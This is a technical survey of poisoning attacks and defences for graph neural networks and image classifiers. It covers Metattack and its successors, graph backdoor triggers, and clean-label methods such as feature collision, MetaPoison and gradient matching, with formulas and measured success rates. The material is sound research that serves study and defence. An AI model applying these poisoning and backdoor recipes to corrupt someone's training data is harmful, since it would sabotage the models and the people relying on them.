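An attacker using Metattack commits to one edge flip at a time and runs out of memory on large graphs. Later researchers worked on both limits and on how the attacker allocates the perturbation budget. Some kept the inner problem, which simulates training, and others dropped it, so their results help show how much it matters on graphs.

### Fractional flips and a shared loss

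Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, let the attacker work with fractional flips until the very end. Each pair of nodes gets a number $s_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and the altered adjacency matrix is

$$G'_{uv} = G_{uv} + (1 - 2G_{uv})\, s_{uv}.$$

Setting $s_{uv} = 1$ adds the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ if it is missing and removes it if it exists. The attacker moves all the $s_{uv}$ values along the gradient at once, then projects them back so that their sum stays within the budget. The projection subtracts the same amount from every value and clips the results to between 0 and 1. With a budget of one flip and three pairs at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it subtracts 0.267, which leaves 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. At the end, the attacker treats the values as probabilities, samples 20 graphs, discards those over budget and keeps the most damaging one.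 Unlike Metattack, this search can reverse an early choice.

In the basic attack, called PGD (projected gradient descent), the model's weights stay fixed. In a second version the learner responds:

$$\max_{s} \, \min_{W} \; \mathcal{L}(G'(s), W).$$

This is simpler than Metattack's problem because the attacker and the learner now share the same loss, so at the learner's optimum the attacker needs only the direct term of the hypergradient. Xu and colleagues alternate 20 training steps with one update of the flips. They avoid differentiating through training by changing the problem, much as Steinhardt and colleagues did for linear models.

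The table gives misclassification rates with 5% of the edges changed and cross-entropy as the loss. "Greedy" is Metattack without retraining.

| Attack | Cora, fixed model | Citeseer, fixed model | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% | – | – |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| PGD | 28.0% | 36.0% | – | – |
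| Min–max | 26.4% | 34.1% | 30.8% | 37.5% |

Attacks that ignore retraining do best against a fixed model, as expected. Min–max and Metattack appear about equal in the retrained columns, but the "retrained" model took its weights from the attack's own alternating updates. Xu and colleagues warn that these weights may be suboptimal, which would inflate the error compared with a real victim that trains from scratch on the finished graph.

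Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) ran that test on PGD, though not on the min–max version, in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. With 5% of Cora's edges changed, a GCN trained on PGD's graph reached 83.7% accuracy, against 83.6% on the clean graph. Metattack lowered accuracy to 76.9%. PGD did somewhat better with a margin loss, which stops rewarding the attacker once a node is clearly misclassified, and lowered accuracy to 80.6%. The cross-entropy version of PGD did much harm only on PolBlogs, where it lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 83.5%, while Metattack lowered it to 76.6%. An attack that looks strongest against fixed weights can lose nearly all its effect when the victim retrains. This is some of the clearest evidence that an indiscriminate attacker on a graph should simulate training.

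### Where Metattack's changes go

Even an attacker that simulates training can waste flips on nodes that are already misclassified. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, traced one reason to the cross-entropy loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to a node's original class. The attacker maximises $-\log p$, whose derivative with respect to $p$ has size $1/p$. A node at $p = 0.1$ gets a weight of 10 and a node at $p = 0.4$ a weight of only 2.5, although the first node is almost certainly misclassified already. Each flip lowers $p$ further and raises the weight, so the attacker keeps returning to the same nodes.

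Their attack, GraD, lowers the sum of the $p$'s themselves, which gives each node equal weight. It otherwise works like Metattack. With 5% of the edges changed, GraD lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than Meta-Self did, with a difference of 4.4 percentage points on Cora, 1.2 on Cora-ML, 4.6 on Citeseer and 6.3 on PolBlogs. It was weaker than Meta-Self in one test on another architecture, GraphSAGE, where accuracy on PolBlogs was 66.0% after GraD and 64.1% after Meta-Self.

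The advantage nearly disappeared when Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison. GraD was ahead of Metattack by 0.1 to 1.5 points on three graphs and behind by 0.5 points on Citeseer. The two teams used different versions of Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, which may explain part of the drop. But PolBlogs had the same number of nodes and edges in both papers, and GraD's advantage on it still fell from 6.3 points to 1.5. The argument about wasted flips is sound, but avoiding the waste may not improve the attack much.

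Yoon and colleagues examined a different imbalance, between flips that involve labelled nodes and flips that don't. When 10% of the nodes have labels, about 81% of all pairs consist of two unlabelled nodes. On Citeseer, Metattack made about 183 flips, of which on average 177.5 were between a labelled and an unlabelled node and 0.5 were between two unlabelled nodes. GraD's flips had almost the same distribution. PGD, with its fixed weights, made about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes.

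The edge flips cluster near labelled nodes because of the indirect term of the hypergradient. Each simulated training step contributes to this term a mixed derivative of the training loss with respect to the weights and the edges. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so an edge has little effect on it unless the edge is close to one. Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the surrogate more labelled nodes and, separately, by freezing its weights. The flips spread out in both cases, but freezing the weights made the attack much weaker.

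They call the pattern a bias towards training nodes. The word "bias" is a little harsh for Metattack, since the victim also trains only on the labelled nodes, and the edges around them are the ones that change its weights. The attack with the frozen surrogate spread its changes more evenly and did less harm, so spreading changes evenly does not in itself make an attack stronger. Still, an attacker who almost never considers four fifths of the node pairs could be missing some useful ones.

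Metacon, the correction by Yoon and colleagues, lets the surrogate learn from the unlabelled nodes. The attacker makes a second copy of the graph with some edges dropped and adds a contrastive loss, which is low when each node has similar outputs in both copies and different nodes have different outputs. This takes on the order of $n^2$ comparisons for $n$ nodes. A version that needs less computation compares the columns of the output table, one for each class, instead of its rows. They prove that, for a linear surrogate with balanced classes and a further condition on its outputs, the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, so lowering the contrastive loss tends to lower the cross-entropy.

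With 5% of the edges changed, the version of Metacon that needs less computation lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than Metattack on Cora, 2.0 on Citeseer, 1.4 on PolBlogs and 0.7 on Cora-ML. These gains are not much larger than the variation between runs. Yoon and colleagues also tuned Metacon's settings over a grid but ran the other attacks with their published settings. The grid included a weight of zero on the contrastive loss, which turns Metacon back into Metattack, so some of the gain could come from the tuning. If the gain is real, it supports simulating training, but with a learner slightly unlike the victim, which doesn't train with a contrastive loss.

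### Graphs too large for a full table

A graph of a million nodes has about 500 billion pairs, and neither Metattack nor PGD can hold a number for each of them. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, use fractional flips but keep only a random block of them in memory. Their method is called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), and it works like this:

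1. Draw a block of pairs at random.
2. Move their numbers along the gradient and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the promising pairs and replace the rest with newly drawn ones.
4. Repeat, then draw several whole graphs from the final probabilities and keep the most damaging.

Drawing pairs without repetition turned out to be slow on graphics cards, so Geisler and colleagues allow repeats and delete the duplicates.

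With a block of ten million pairs, the attacker needs only 40 megabytes to store the numbers. But in a graph of a million nodes, such a block holds only one pair in 50,000, and most pairs will never be in a block, even over hundreds of rounds. The attack therefore relies on many edges being almost as harmful as the most harmful ones, which seems likely in a large graph but isn't guaranteed.

The blocks make the outer problem smaller but don't change the inner one. An attacker can either hold the weights fixed or combine the blocks with simulated training. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) takes the second approach, extending Meta-PGD, a poisoning version of PGD. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts the block method to graphs in which several edges can join the same two nodes. It draws random blocks of edges and, for each edge, a random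 set of nodes it might be moved to.

### Cutting edges and relearning the graph

Most of Metattack's changes add edges between nodes of different classes, and such nodes usually have different features. One kind of defence therefore removes edges between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard, for instance, compares the two nodes joined by each edge, gives the edge less weight if they differ, and cuts it if they differ too much. This approach also removes some genuine edges, and it relies on the assumption that neighbours tend to be alike, which is true of citation networks but not of every graph.

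A second kind of defence learns a new graph. Pro-GNN, from 2020, trains the adjacency matrix alongside the network's weights. The learned graph should stay close to the one received, have few edges, join nodes with similar features and help the network fit its labels. It should also have low rank, meaning that a few patterns of connection explain most of it, as they often do in real networks. Edges added by an attacker tend to break those patterns. The method needs a table of all pairs of nodes, so it has the same trouble with large graphs as Metattack.

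Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020), in *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, avoid using the edges for prediction. They train a graph network together with an ordinary network that takes only the features as input and learns to imitate the graph network's predictions. The imitation is meant to be closest where the graph network is most certain. (The printed formula does the opposite, since it gives a node with uncertainty $U$ a weight proportional to $1 + U$.) After training, the defender uses only the second network, so changing edges at that stage has no effect, but poisoned edges can still distort the predictions it learns to imitate. Against Metattack, with up to 10% of the edges changed, accuracy was 3 to 5% higher than with the baselines.

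Shanthamallu and colleagues used ready-made poisons from a software library. The attacker had optimised them against a plain GCN without knowing about the defence. This was normal practice, but it had the same weakness as the early tests of TRIM on regression.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested seven of the most popular defences against an attacker who knows the defence, designing a separate attack for each. The defences included methods that clean the graph, change the network or change its training.

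For example, if a defender deletes edges between papers that share fewer than two words, the attacker can restrict the search to pairs that share at least two. If the defence changes training instead, the attacker has to simulate the changed training, which makes the inner problem harder.

All seven defences were less robust than earlier papers had reported, and an undefended GCN outperformed some of them. This was true of attacks on single nodes and on whole graphs, and of both poisoning and evasion. Mujkanovic and colleagues write that almost no earlier paper on a supposedly robust graph network had tested it this way. They also released the altered graphs from their attacks as a minimum test that any new defence should pass before its inventors attack it themselves.

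This result supports the bilevel view. A defence can look effective when the poison was made for a learner other than the defended one. The attacker finds the defence's real weakness by anticipating how the defended learner will respond to the poison.

### Equal tuning

An unfair test can make an attack, as well as a defence, look better than it is. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks on single nodes under one set of rules, in about 453,000 experiments on six graphs. They tuned the victim models and the attackers' surrogates over the same settings, using clean data. They repeated everything three times on each of five random splits of the nodes. The attacker could change one to five edges or features for each target.

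Researchers usually choose targets by Nettack's protocol, which takes 20 nodes with the highest or lowest classification margins and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues also changed this step, using 50 nodes that included the ten best-connected and the ten least-connected nodes that the model classified correctly.

The table shows how often the retrained victim misclassified its target after a single change. FGA follows a plain gradient, SGA searches only a small subgraph around the target, and GOttack picks nodes by their structural role. L1D-RND is a deliberately naive baseline that picks nodes by degree and features, without a surrogate model.

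| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5% | 7.5% | 36.4% | 6.0% |
| GOttack | 33.3% | 10.3% | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| PR-BCD | 32.8% | 8.9% | 34.3% | 3.2% |
| PGD | 31.7% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 3.2% |
| FGA | 30.0% | 7.5% | 31.9% | 4.4% |
| SGA | 29.3% | 9.6% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| L1D-RND | 15.5% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 4.8% |

Nettack, the oldest method in the table, ranked best on graphs where neighbours tend to share a class. Its average rank in poisoning, across all budgets and four undefended victim models, was 1.65, and FGA came second at 3.23. So newer attacks had not clearly improved on a method from 2018. On two graphs where neighbours tend to differ in class, the order almost reversed. FGA ranked first at 1.92, the naive baseline second at 2.33, and Nettack second to last at 5.48.

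Several older claims look weaker under these rules. Every attack did badly on well-connected nodes, with misclassification rates of 5% to 28% even without a defence. Earlier tests seldom included such nodes and so overstated the danger. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned victims were generally easier to attack, and for one pairing of attack and victim, tuning changed the misclassification rate by about 15 points on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the victim more robust. Against defended models, the naive baseline beat all the other attacks in 18 of 45 poisoning settings.

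Scale was also a problem. On a network of 169,343 papers, only SGA, PR-BCD and the naive baseline finished within 120 hours. With five changes, SGA made a retrained GCN misclassify 58.7% of the targets, compared with 39.3% for PR-BCD and 38.7% for the baseline.

GNNGuard was the best defence on the graphs where neighbouring nodes are similar, as the table suggests. On one of the other graphs, a network of web pages called Chameleon, it cut every edge and scored zero, the best possible score, against all attacks. That score is weak evidence for the defence, because changes to edges can't affect a model that uses none, and the test counts only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. Ngo and colleagues also largely left out attacks designed against particular defences, so GNNGuard's figures are probably optimistic.

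None of the seven attacks differentiates through training, and Metattack, which isn't aimed at single nodes, was not among them. Yet the attacks worked better as poisons than as evasions. With one change, Nettack's average rate rose from 27.8% when the victim kept its weights to 32.5% when it retrained. PGD's indiscriminate attack on Cora, however, was weaker when the victim retrained. As in Nettack's original tests, a frozen surrogate often seems to be enough for an attacker with one target, so the case for solving the inner problem is much weaker for these attacks than for attacks on overall accuracy.

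### Features from language models

Many newer systems use a language model to turn each node's text into features, instead of recording which words the text contains. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such victim models, combining eight ways of producing the features with three graph networks. They used six attacks on the edges, some aimed at single nodes and some at overall accuracy, and three attacks on the text, which changed characters, words or sentences.

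The victims with language-model features were more accurate under attack than a baseline with simple word features, and they lost a smaller share of their clean accuracy. The difference was largest when the attacker made many changes. The language models might have seen the standard data sets, including the labels, during their own training, so Ma and colleagues added a data set released after many of these models. They found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness. They attribute the robustness to the features, which carry more information about a node's class and its place in the graph. A model with good features presumably relies less on a node's neighbours, so bad neighbours harm it less.

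An attack that changed both edges and text did more damage than changing only one of them. A defence that used language-model features to clean the graph sometimes raised accuracy above its level on the unpoisoned graph.

The attacker in this study knows the data but not the victim model, so the poisons have to transfer from surrogate models. Language-model features may be robust, or the surrogates may have been too unlike the victims. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to attack a victim by simulating its own training, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for the defences. Until then, the study provides little evidence about whether the inner problem is worth solving.

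### A bilevel backdoor

In a graph backdoor, the trigger is a small group of extra nodes, and the attacker wants the trained model to assign any node carrying a trigger to a chosen class. Most such attacks also change the labels of the poisoned training nodes. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) consider an attacker who cannot change labels and so can attach triggers only to nodes that already belong to the chosen class. The model need not learn the trigger, because the nodes' ordinary features and neighbours already explain their labels. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes hardly helped the older attacks. On Pubmed, the success rate of the best one rose from 71.1% to 71.5%.

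Their attack, Ba-Logic, trains a generator with parameters $\phi$ that produces a trigger $g_\phi(v)$ for each node $v$. With $c$ for the chosen class, the generator solves

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_v \Bigl[ \ell\bigl(f_{W^*}(v, g_\phi(v)),\, c\bigr) - \beta\, S_{W^*}(v, g_\phi(v)) \Bigr],$$

where $W^*$ is the result of training on the graph with the triggers in place. The first term asks the trained model to assign the node to class $c$. The second asks it to rely on the trigger, and $S$ measures this by how strongly the model's score for $c$ responds to the features of the trigger's nodes. In practice, the attacker requires this response to exceed the response to the node's genuine neighbours by a set margin, since simply maximising it would ruin the model. He also poisons the training nodes about which a clean model is least certain, and keeps the triggers similar to the nodes they attach to.

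Against a GCN, Ba-Logic succeeded on 98.5% of targets on Cora, compared with 68.3% for the best older method, while accuracy on clean nodes stayed at 83.6%. On the network of 169,343 papers, the figures were 98.0% and 69.7%. On that network, Ba-Logic also succeeded on 95.4% of targets against GNNGuard, and on at least 80% against four defences that Zhang and colleagues designed for the purpose. The comparison disadvantages the older methods, because most of them were built for an attacker who can change labels.

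Zhang and colleagues only partly solve the problem as a bilevel one. They update the surrogate for a few steps, then hold its weights fixed while they improve the generator, which drops the indirect term of the hypergradient. The same shortcut made the first-order version of Metattack perform badly. It probably works here because a backdoor attacker also controls the input at test time, so the trigger has a large direct effect on the prediction. The attacker still needs to train the surrogate on the current triggers, but apparently does not need to differentiate through that training.

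### An attack without gradients

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, published in October, do without gradients altogether. Their attacker changes node features by a matrix $\Delta X$ and wants to move the model's outputs as far as possible. For a two-layer linear GCN with fixed weights $W$, the problem is

$$\max_{\Delta X} \lVert \hat G^2 \,\Delta X\, W \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta X \rVert_F^2 \le \gamma,$$

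and it has an explicit solution. The attacker changes every node in the same direction, the one that $W$ stretches most, by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d_u}$. A node with eight neighbours ($d_u = 9$) therefore gets a change three times as large as a node with none. The graph determines the sizes and the weights determine the direction, which is the "separation" of the title.

A version for single targets took about 5 milliseconds per node on Cora, compared with 352 for Nettack restricted to feature changes. With five feature changes, it succeeded on 23.0% of targets, against 19.5% for Nettack. Each of the five runs had 40 targets, so the difference is seven nodes out of 200. The gap was larger on Citeseer, at 19.5% against 10.5%. When features could take any value, attacks made for a GCN worked almost as well on four other architectures. With binary features, only 21% to 69% of the effect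 carried over.

The attack is impressively fast, but it starts from a trained model and doesn't retrain it. It shows that an evader may not need gradients. A poisoner would still have to work out how training changes the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the explicit solution doesn't help with that.

### Training against false labels

A defender can also anticipate the attacker, as Xu and colleagues did in 2019 by reversing the order of their game so that the learner trains on graphs that PGD keeps altering. When the attacker could change up to 5% of the edges, this training lowered the error under attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% without reducing clean accuracy. But when the attacker changed 10% of the edges, the model trained for 5% misclassified 32.1% of the nodes, barely fewer than the undefended model's 32.7%.

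Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, another paper from October, apply the idea to false labels. Their method, CoLAT, starts from labels that may already be poisoned and repeats three steps:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a second network, the detector, which learns to place neighbours with the same label close together and neighbours with different labels apart.
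3. Take the nodes whose labels fit worst with their neighbours and give each the label that raises the classifier's loss most.

The classifier trains on labels that keep changing where they are least trustworthy. Ideally, the method would search for the worst set of false labels at every step, but that is intractable, so the detector narrows the choice.

Bissessur and colleagues tested CoLAT against two attacks that make the inner problem tractable by replacing the network's training with a simpler model. When the NTK attack falsified 20% of the labels, an undefended GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 53.8% on Cora-ML and from 74.1% to 36.8% on Citeseer. With CoLAT, accuracy was 66.9% on Cora-ML and 66.7% on Citeseer. When the labels were clean, CoLAT was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on both graphs.

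CoLAT seems to do more than repair labels. In one run, accuracy rose by about 12% even though the number of false labels in the training set increased from 28 to 31. CoLAT corrected ten false labels but falsified 13 that had been right. When NTK falsified 20% of the labels on Cora-ML, using the detector only once, to correct labels before ordinary training, raised accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with 13 for the full method.

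Responding repeatedly to a simulated attacker helped the defender much more than cleaning the data once, which supports treating the attacker's and defender's problems together. The gains were smaller on a graph with neighbouring nodes that often differ in class, where the detector has less information to use. The tests used attacks from earlier papers, whose attackers did not know about CoLAT.

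## Changing chosen predictions of deep networks, 2018 to 2026

In 2017 it looked as though optimised poisons might not work on deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues had barely affected a convolutional network by differentiating through its training, and Koh and Liang had succeeded against a larger network only by freezing every layer except the last. Most later attacks aimed to change a single prediction. The attacker picks one image, called the target, and tries to make the trained network assign it to a particular wrong class without altering the image.

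### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to do this without solving the inner problem. Their victim takes a network that someone else has trained, keeps most of it as a fixed feature extractor $f$, and trains only a new last layer. The attacker knows $f$. Starting from an ordinary image $b$ of the wrong class, the attacker looks for the poison

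$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is the target. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps its pixels close to $b$, so that a person would still give it $b$'s label. An image can satisfy both because small changes to many pixels add up. If a feature were a sum of 3,000 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, changing every pixel by 0.01 could move the feature by 30.

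The last layer is linear, so it scores an image by $s(x) = u \cdot f(x) + c$, which is positive for the wrong class. Whatever $u$ and $c$ training produces,

$$|s(p) - s(t)| \le \lVert u \rVert \, \lVert f(p) - f(t) \rVert.$$

If the trained layer fits the poison's label by some margin, and the target's features are close enough to the poison's, the layer gives the target the same label. The attacker only has to predict that the trained weights will fit the poison and won't be very large, not what the weights will be.

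Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's task of telling dogs from fish. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them. One poisoned image changed the target's prediction in all 1,099 trials, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's attack, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%. Shafahi and colleagues warn that the attack won't generally succeed every time on other tasks.

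The argument breaks down when the victim retrains all the layers, because $f$ then changes. Shafahi and colleagues saw this in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. With a single poison, retraining changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. The attack worked better with 50 poisons, each blended with a copy of the target at 30% opacity, and the network then classified about 60% of the chosen birds as dogs. The victim still started from trained weights, which is easier for the attacker than training from scratch.

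Feature collision also requires the attacker to have the right $f$. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) considers an attacker who has to guess it. Its method, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons $p_j$ so that $f(t) = \sum_j c_j f(p_j)$, with nonnegative weights $c_j$ that add up to 1. Then $s(t) = \sum_j c_j s(p_j)$, so if the last layer gives every poison the wrong class's label, the target must get it too, however far away the poisons are. The attacker tries to arrange this for several feature extractors at once, hoping that it also holds for the victim's. A later version, Bullseye Polytope, puts the target near the middle of the poisons, where a small difference between extractors is less likely to leave it outside. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) ranks both methods above feature collision. Both still depend on features that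 the victim's training changes little, and Cinà and colleagues point out that they may fail when the victim trains the whole model from scratch.

### Two steps of training, 24 networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the bilevel problem and simulated only a small piece of training. Let $L_a(w)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when a network with weights $w$ gives the target the wrong label. From some current weights $w_0$, the attacker takes two training steps on the poisoned data,

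$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D \cup D', w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \eta \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D \cup D', w_1),$$

and then moves the poisons $D'$ down the gradient of $L_a(w_2)$, differentiating through both steps.

The attacker simulates only two training steps, although real training takes tens of thousands, mainly because the attacker doesn't know the victim's random seed. A longer simulation would follow the wrong network. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made with a single surrogate fitted that surrogate at one point in its training and had no effect on a new one. Even two steps would give 64% of the learner's full response to the poison in the three-number example with a step size of 0.1.

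The attacker keeps 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In each of 60 rounds, the attacker looks two training steps ahead from every surrogate, averages the 24 losses and updates the poisons. Each surrogate then trains for another epoch on clean data, restarting from new random weights when it reaches the end of its schedule. The surrogates therefore never go through a whole training run with the poisons. In one experiment, the finished poisons didn't get the target misclassified within two steps on average. They moved the network slightly toward the misclassification, and these small changes added up over the victim's training.

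To keep the poisoned images inconspicuous, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and shift their colours slightly.

Huang and colleagues contrast their two steps with earlier attacks that unrolled all of training. They mistakenly list Mei and Zhu's attack among these, though it used implicit differentiation instead of unrolling.

### What MetaPoison achieved

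MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons and no blended copies of the target, under the same conditions as Shafahi and colleagues' test that retrained all layers. The poisons' features didn't collide with the target's, so the attack worked in some other way.

The more important test was on networks trained from scratch, where feature collision never succeeded. With 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, MetaPoison succeeded in 40 to 90% of trials, depending on the type of network and the two classes. On a ResNet20, a common 20-layer design, it got a bird labeled as a dog in 72% of trials. The success rate fell sharply as the number of poisons dropped from 500 to 50, though even a single altered dog image occasionally worked. Poisons made on a ResNet20 also succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two other network designs tested.

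Huang and colleagues then uploaded a poisoned CIFAR-10 to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains image classifiers. With as few as 250 poisons, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of cases, even though they didn't know what network the service used or how it was trained. The estimates are rough because they trained only 20 models for each number of poisons.

In the paper's ablation tests, simulating many networks helped the attacker much more than simulating each one for longer. Poisons made with one surrogate instead of 24 were ineffective. One look-ahead step was worse than two, but two to nine steps gave about the same result, and twelve was only slightly better. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%.

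The optimiser still fell short of the best possible poisons. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisons together and drew 500 of them for one test, where they did better than a set of 500 made on its own. Both sets altered the same 500 images, so the optimiser could in principle have found the better set directly.

Making 500 poisons took about six hours on a graphics processor. By default, the victim models didn't use data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Turning it on weakened the attack only moderately. MetaPoison could also lower overall accuracy, but only by a few percentage points.

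### Matching the gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a much cheaper objective. When the victim takes one training step of size $\eta$, the attacker's loss becomes, to first order,

$$L_a(w - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}) \approx L_a(w) - \eta \, \lVert \nabla L_a \rVert \, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the attacker's gradient and the training gradient. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the victim lowers the attacker's loss simply by training.

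An attacker who could insert the target itself with the wrong label would get a perfect match, because the training loss would then include the attacker's loss. An attacker who can't do that can still look for small changes $\Delta_i$ to correctly labelled images $x_i$ that imitate the target's gradient:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; 1 - \cos\Bigl( \nabla L_a(w),\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i, w) \Bigr).$$

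Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $w$ is fixed at the weights of a network already trained on clean data. This is close to unrolling a single step, since one unrolled step gives the first formula under a linear approximation of the attacker's loss. Taking the cosine removes the effect of the gradients' lengths, which vary a great deal during training. The attacker never has to retrain the surrogate, and each update uses only the poisoned images, not the whole training set.

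The poisons can work without outweighing the clean data altogether. Suppose that the attacker's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the clean data contribute $(-1, 3)$, so that training on clean data raises the attacker's loss. If the poisons add $(2, 0)$, the total is $(1, 3)$, which is about 72 degrees from the attacker's gradient, so each small step lowers the attacker's loss slightly.

### When matching is enough

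Geiping and colleagues give conditions under which this works. The attacker's loss must have a lower limit, and its gradient must not change by more than $\lambda$ times the distance the weights move. A training step then certainly lowers the attacker's loss if

$$\eta < \frac{\cos\theta}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\lVert \nabla L_a \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert}.$$

(The printed proposition has the last fraction upside down, but its proof has it this way.)

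They also state, incorrectly, that if $\cos\theta$ stays above some positive number, the victim will end up where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. Suppose the training loss is $w^2/2$, the attacker's loss is $w$ for positive $w$ and levels off smoothly below zero, and training starts at $w = 1$. Both gradients are positive throughout training, so $\cos\theta$ is always 1. But training converges to $w = 0$, where the gradient of the attacker's loss is still 1. The proof treats every step as if it had the largest permitted size, which grows without limit as the training gradient shrinks. Alignment therefore makes training lower the attacker's loss, but doesn't guarantee that the loss falls enough to change the prediction.

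The hardest condition to meet is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training, because the attacker matches them at only one setting of the weights and the victim's model passes through thousands of others. The evidence that they can stay aligned is experimental. In a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the average angle between the gradients stayed below 90 degrees throughout training on poisoned data, but soon rose above that with clean data.

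### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Because their method needed less computation, Geiping and colleagues could attack ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They altered 0.05% of the training images, or roughly 640, changing each pixel value by at most 8. They tested ten targets with one training run each, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch gave eight of the ten the intended wrong label. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, using a trained network that anyone can download. They estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

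The attack was weaker on Google's commercial service. Geiping and colleagues tried one target, allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32, and trained five models on the poisoned ImageNet. The wrong label was the top prediction in one model and among the top five in all of them.

On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons and changes of up to 16, gradient matching succeeded against a ResNet-18 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5%, Bullseye Polytope's objective 3.8% and feature collision's 1.3%. The heuristics did much better on a shallower network with changes of up to 32, where Bullseye reached 79% and feature collision 53%, compared with 86% for gradient matching.

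It isn't clear how much of gradient matching's lead over MetaPoison comes from its objective. The victims in these tests used data augmentation, and Geiping and colleagues also simulated random crops and flips while making their poisons. MetaPoison's standard settings don't include augmentation. When Geiping and colleagues left out the simulation, gradient matching's success rate fell from 91% to 33%, below MetaPoison's, so anticipating the victim's augmentation apparently mattered as much as the choice of objective. Gradient matching would still need far less computation, since it uses one surrogate instead of 24.

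### Attacks under equal conditions

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret when every paper uses its own networks and limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated several attacks in their original settings, then changed the settings one at a time. Feature collision initially succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. These rates fell to 51% and 19% when the victim's network had been trained with data augmentation and stochastic gradient descent, the most common optimiser. The success rate of a backdoor attack fell from 69% to as little as 18% on a ResNet-18, a more realistic choice than the networks in the original paper.

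Some "clean-label" poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable image of a cat. Limiting all the attacks to changing each pixel value by at most 8 weakened every one. Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to measuring budgets as a percentage of the training set, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on the size of the set.

They turned their tests into a public benchmark, which Geiping and colleagues then used for gradient matching. The table shows success rates against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons, changes of at most 8, and 100 trials.

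| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, six surrogates | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The heuristics that avoid the inner problem are useless here. This is strong evidence that an attacker has to account for training when the victim starts from scratch. The single surrogate was a ResNet-18, and its poisons hardly transferred to VGG11, an older network type. The six surrogates included two of each type, so the 35% in the last row is for an attacker who had guessed that the victim might use VGG11.

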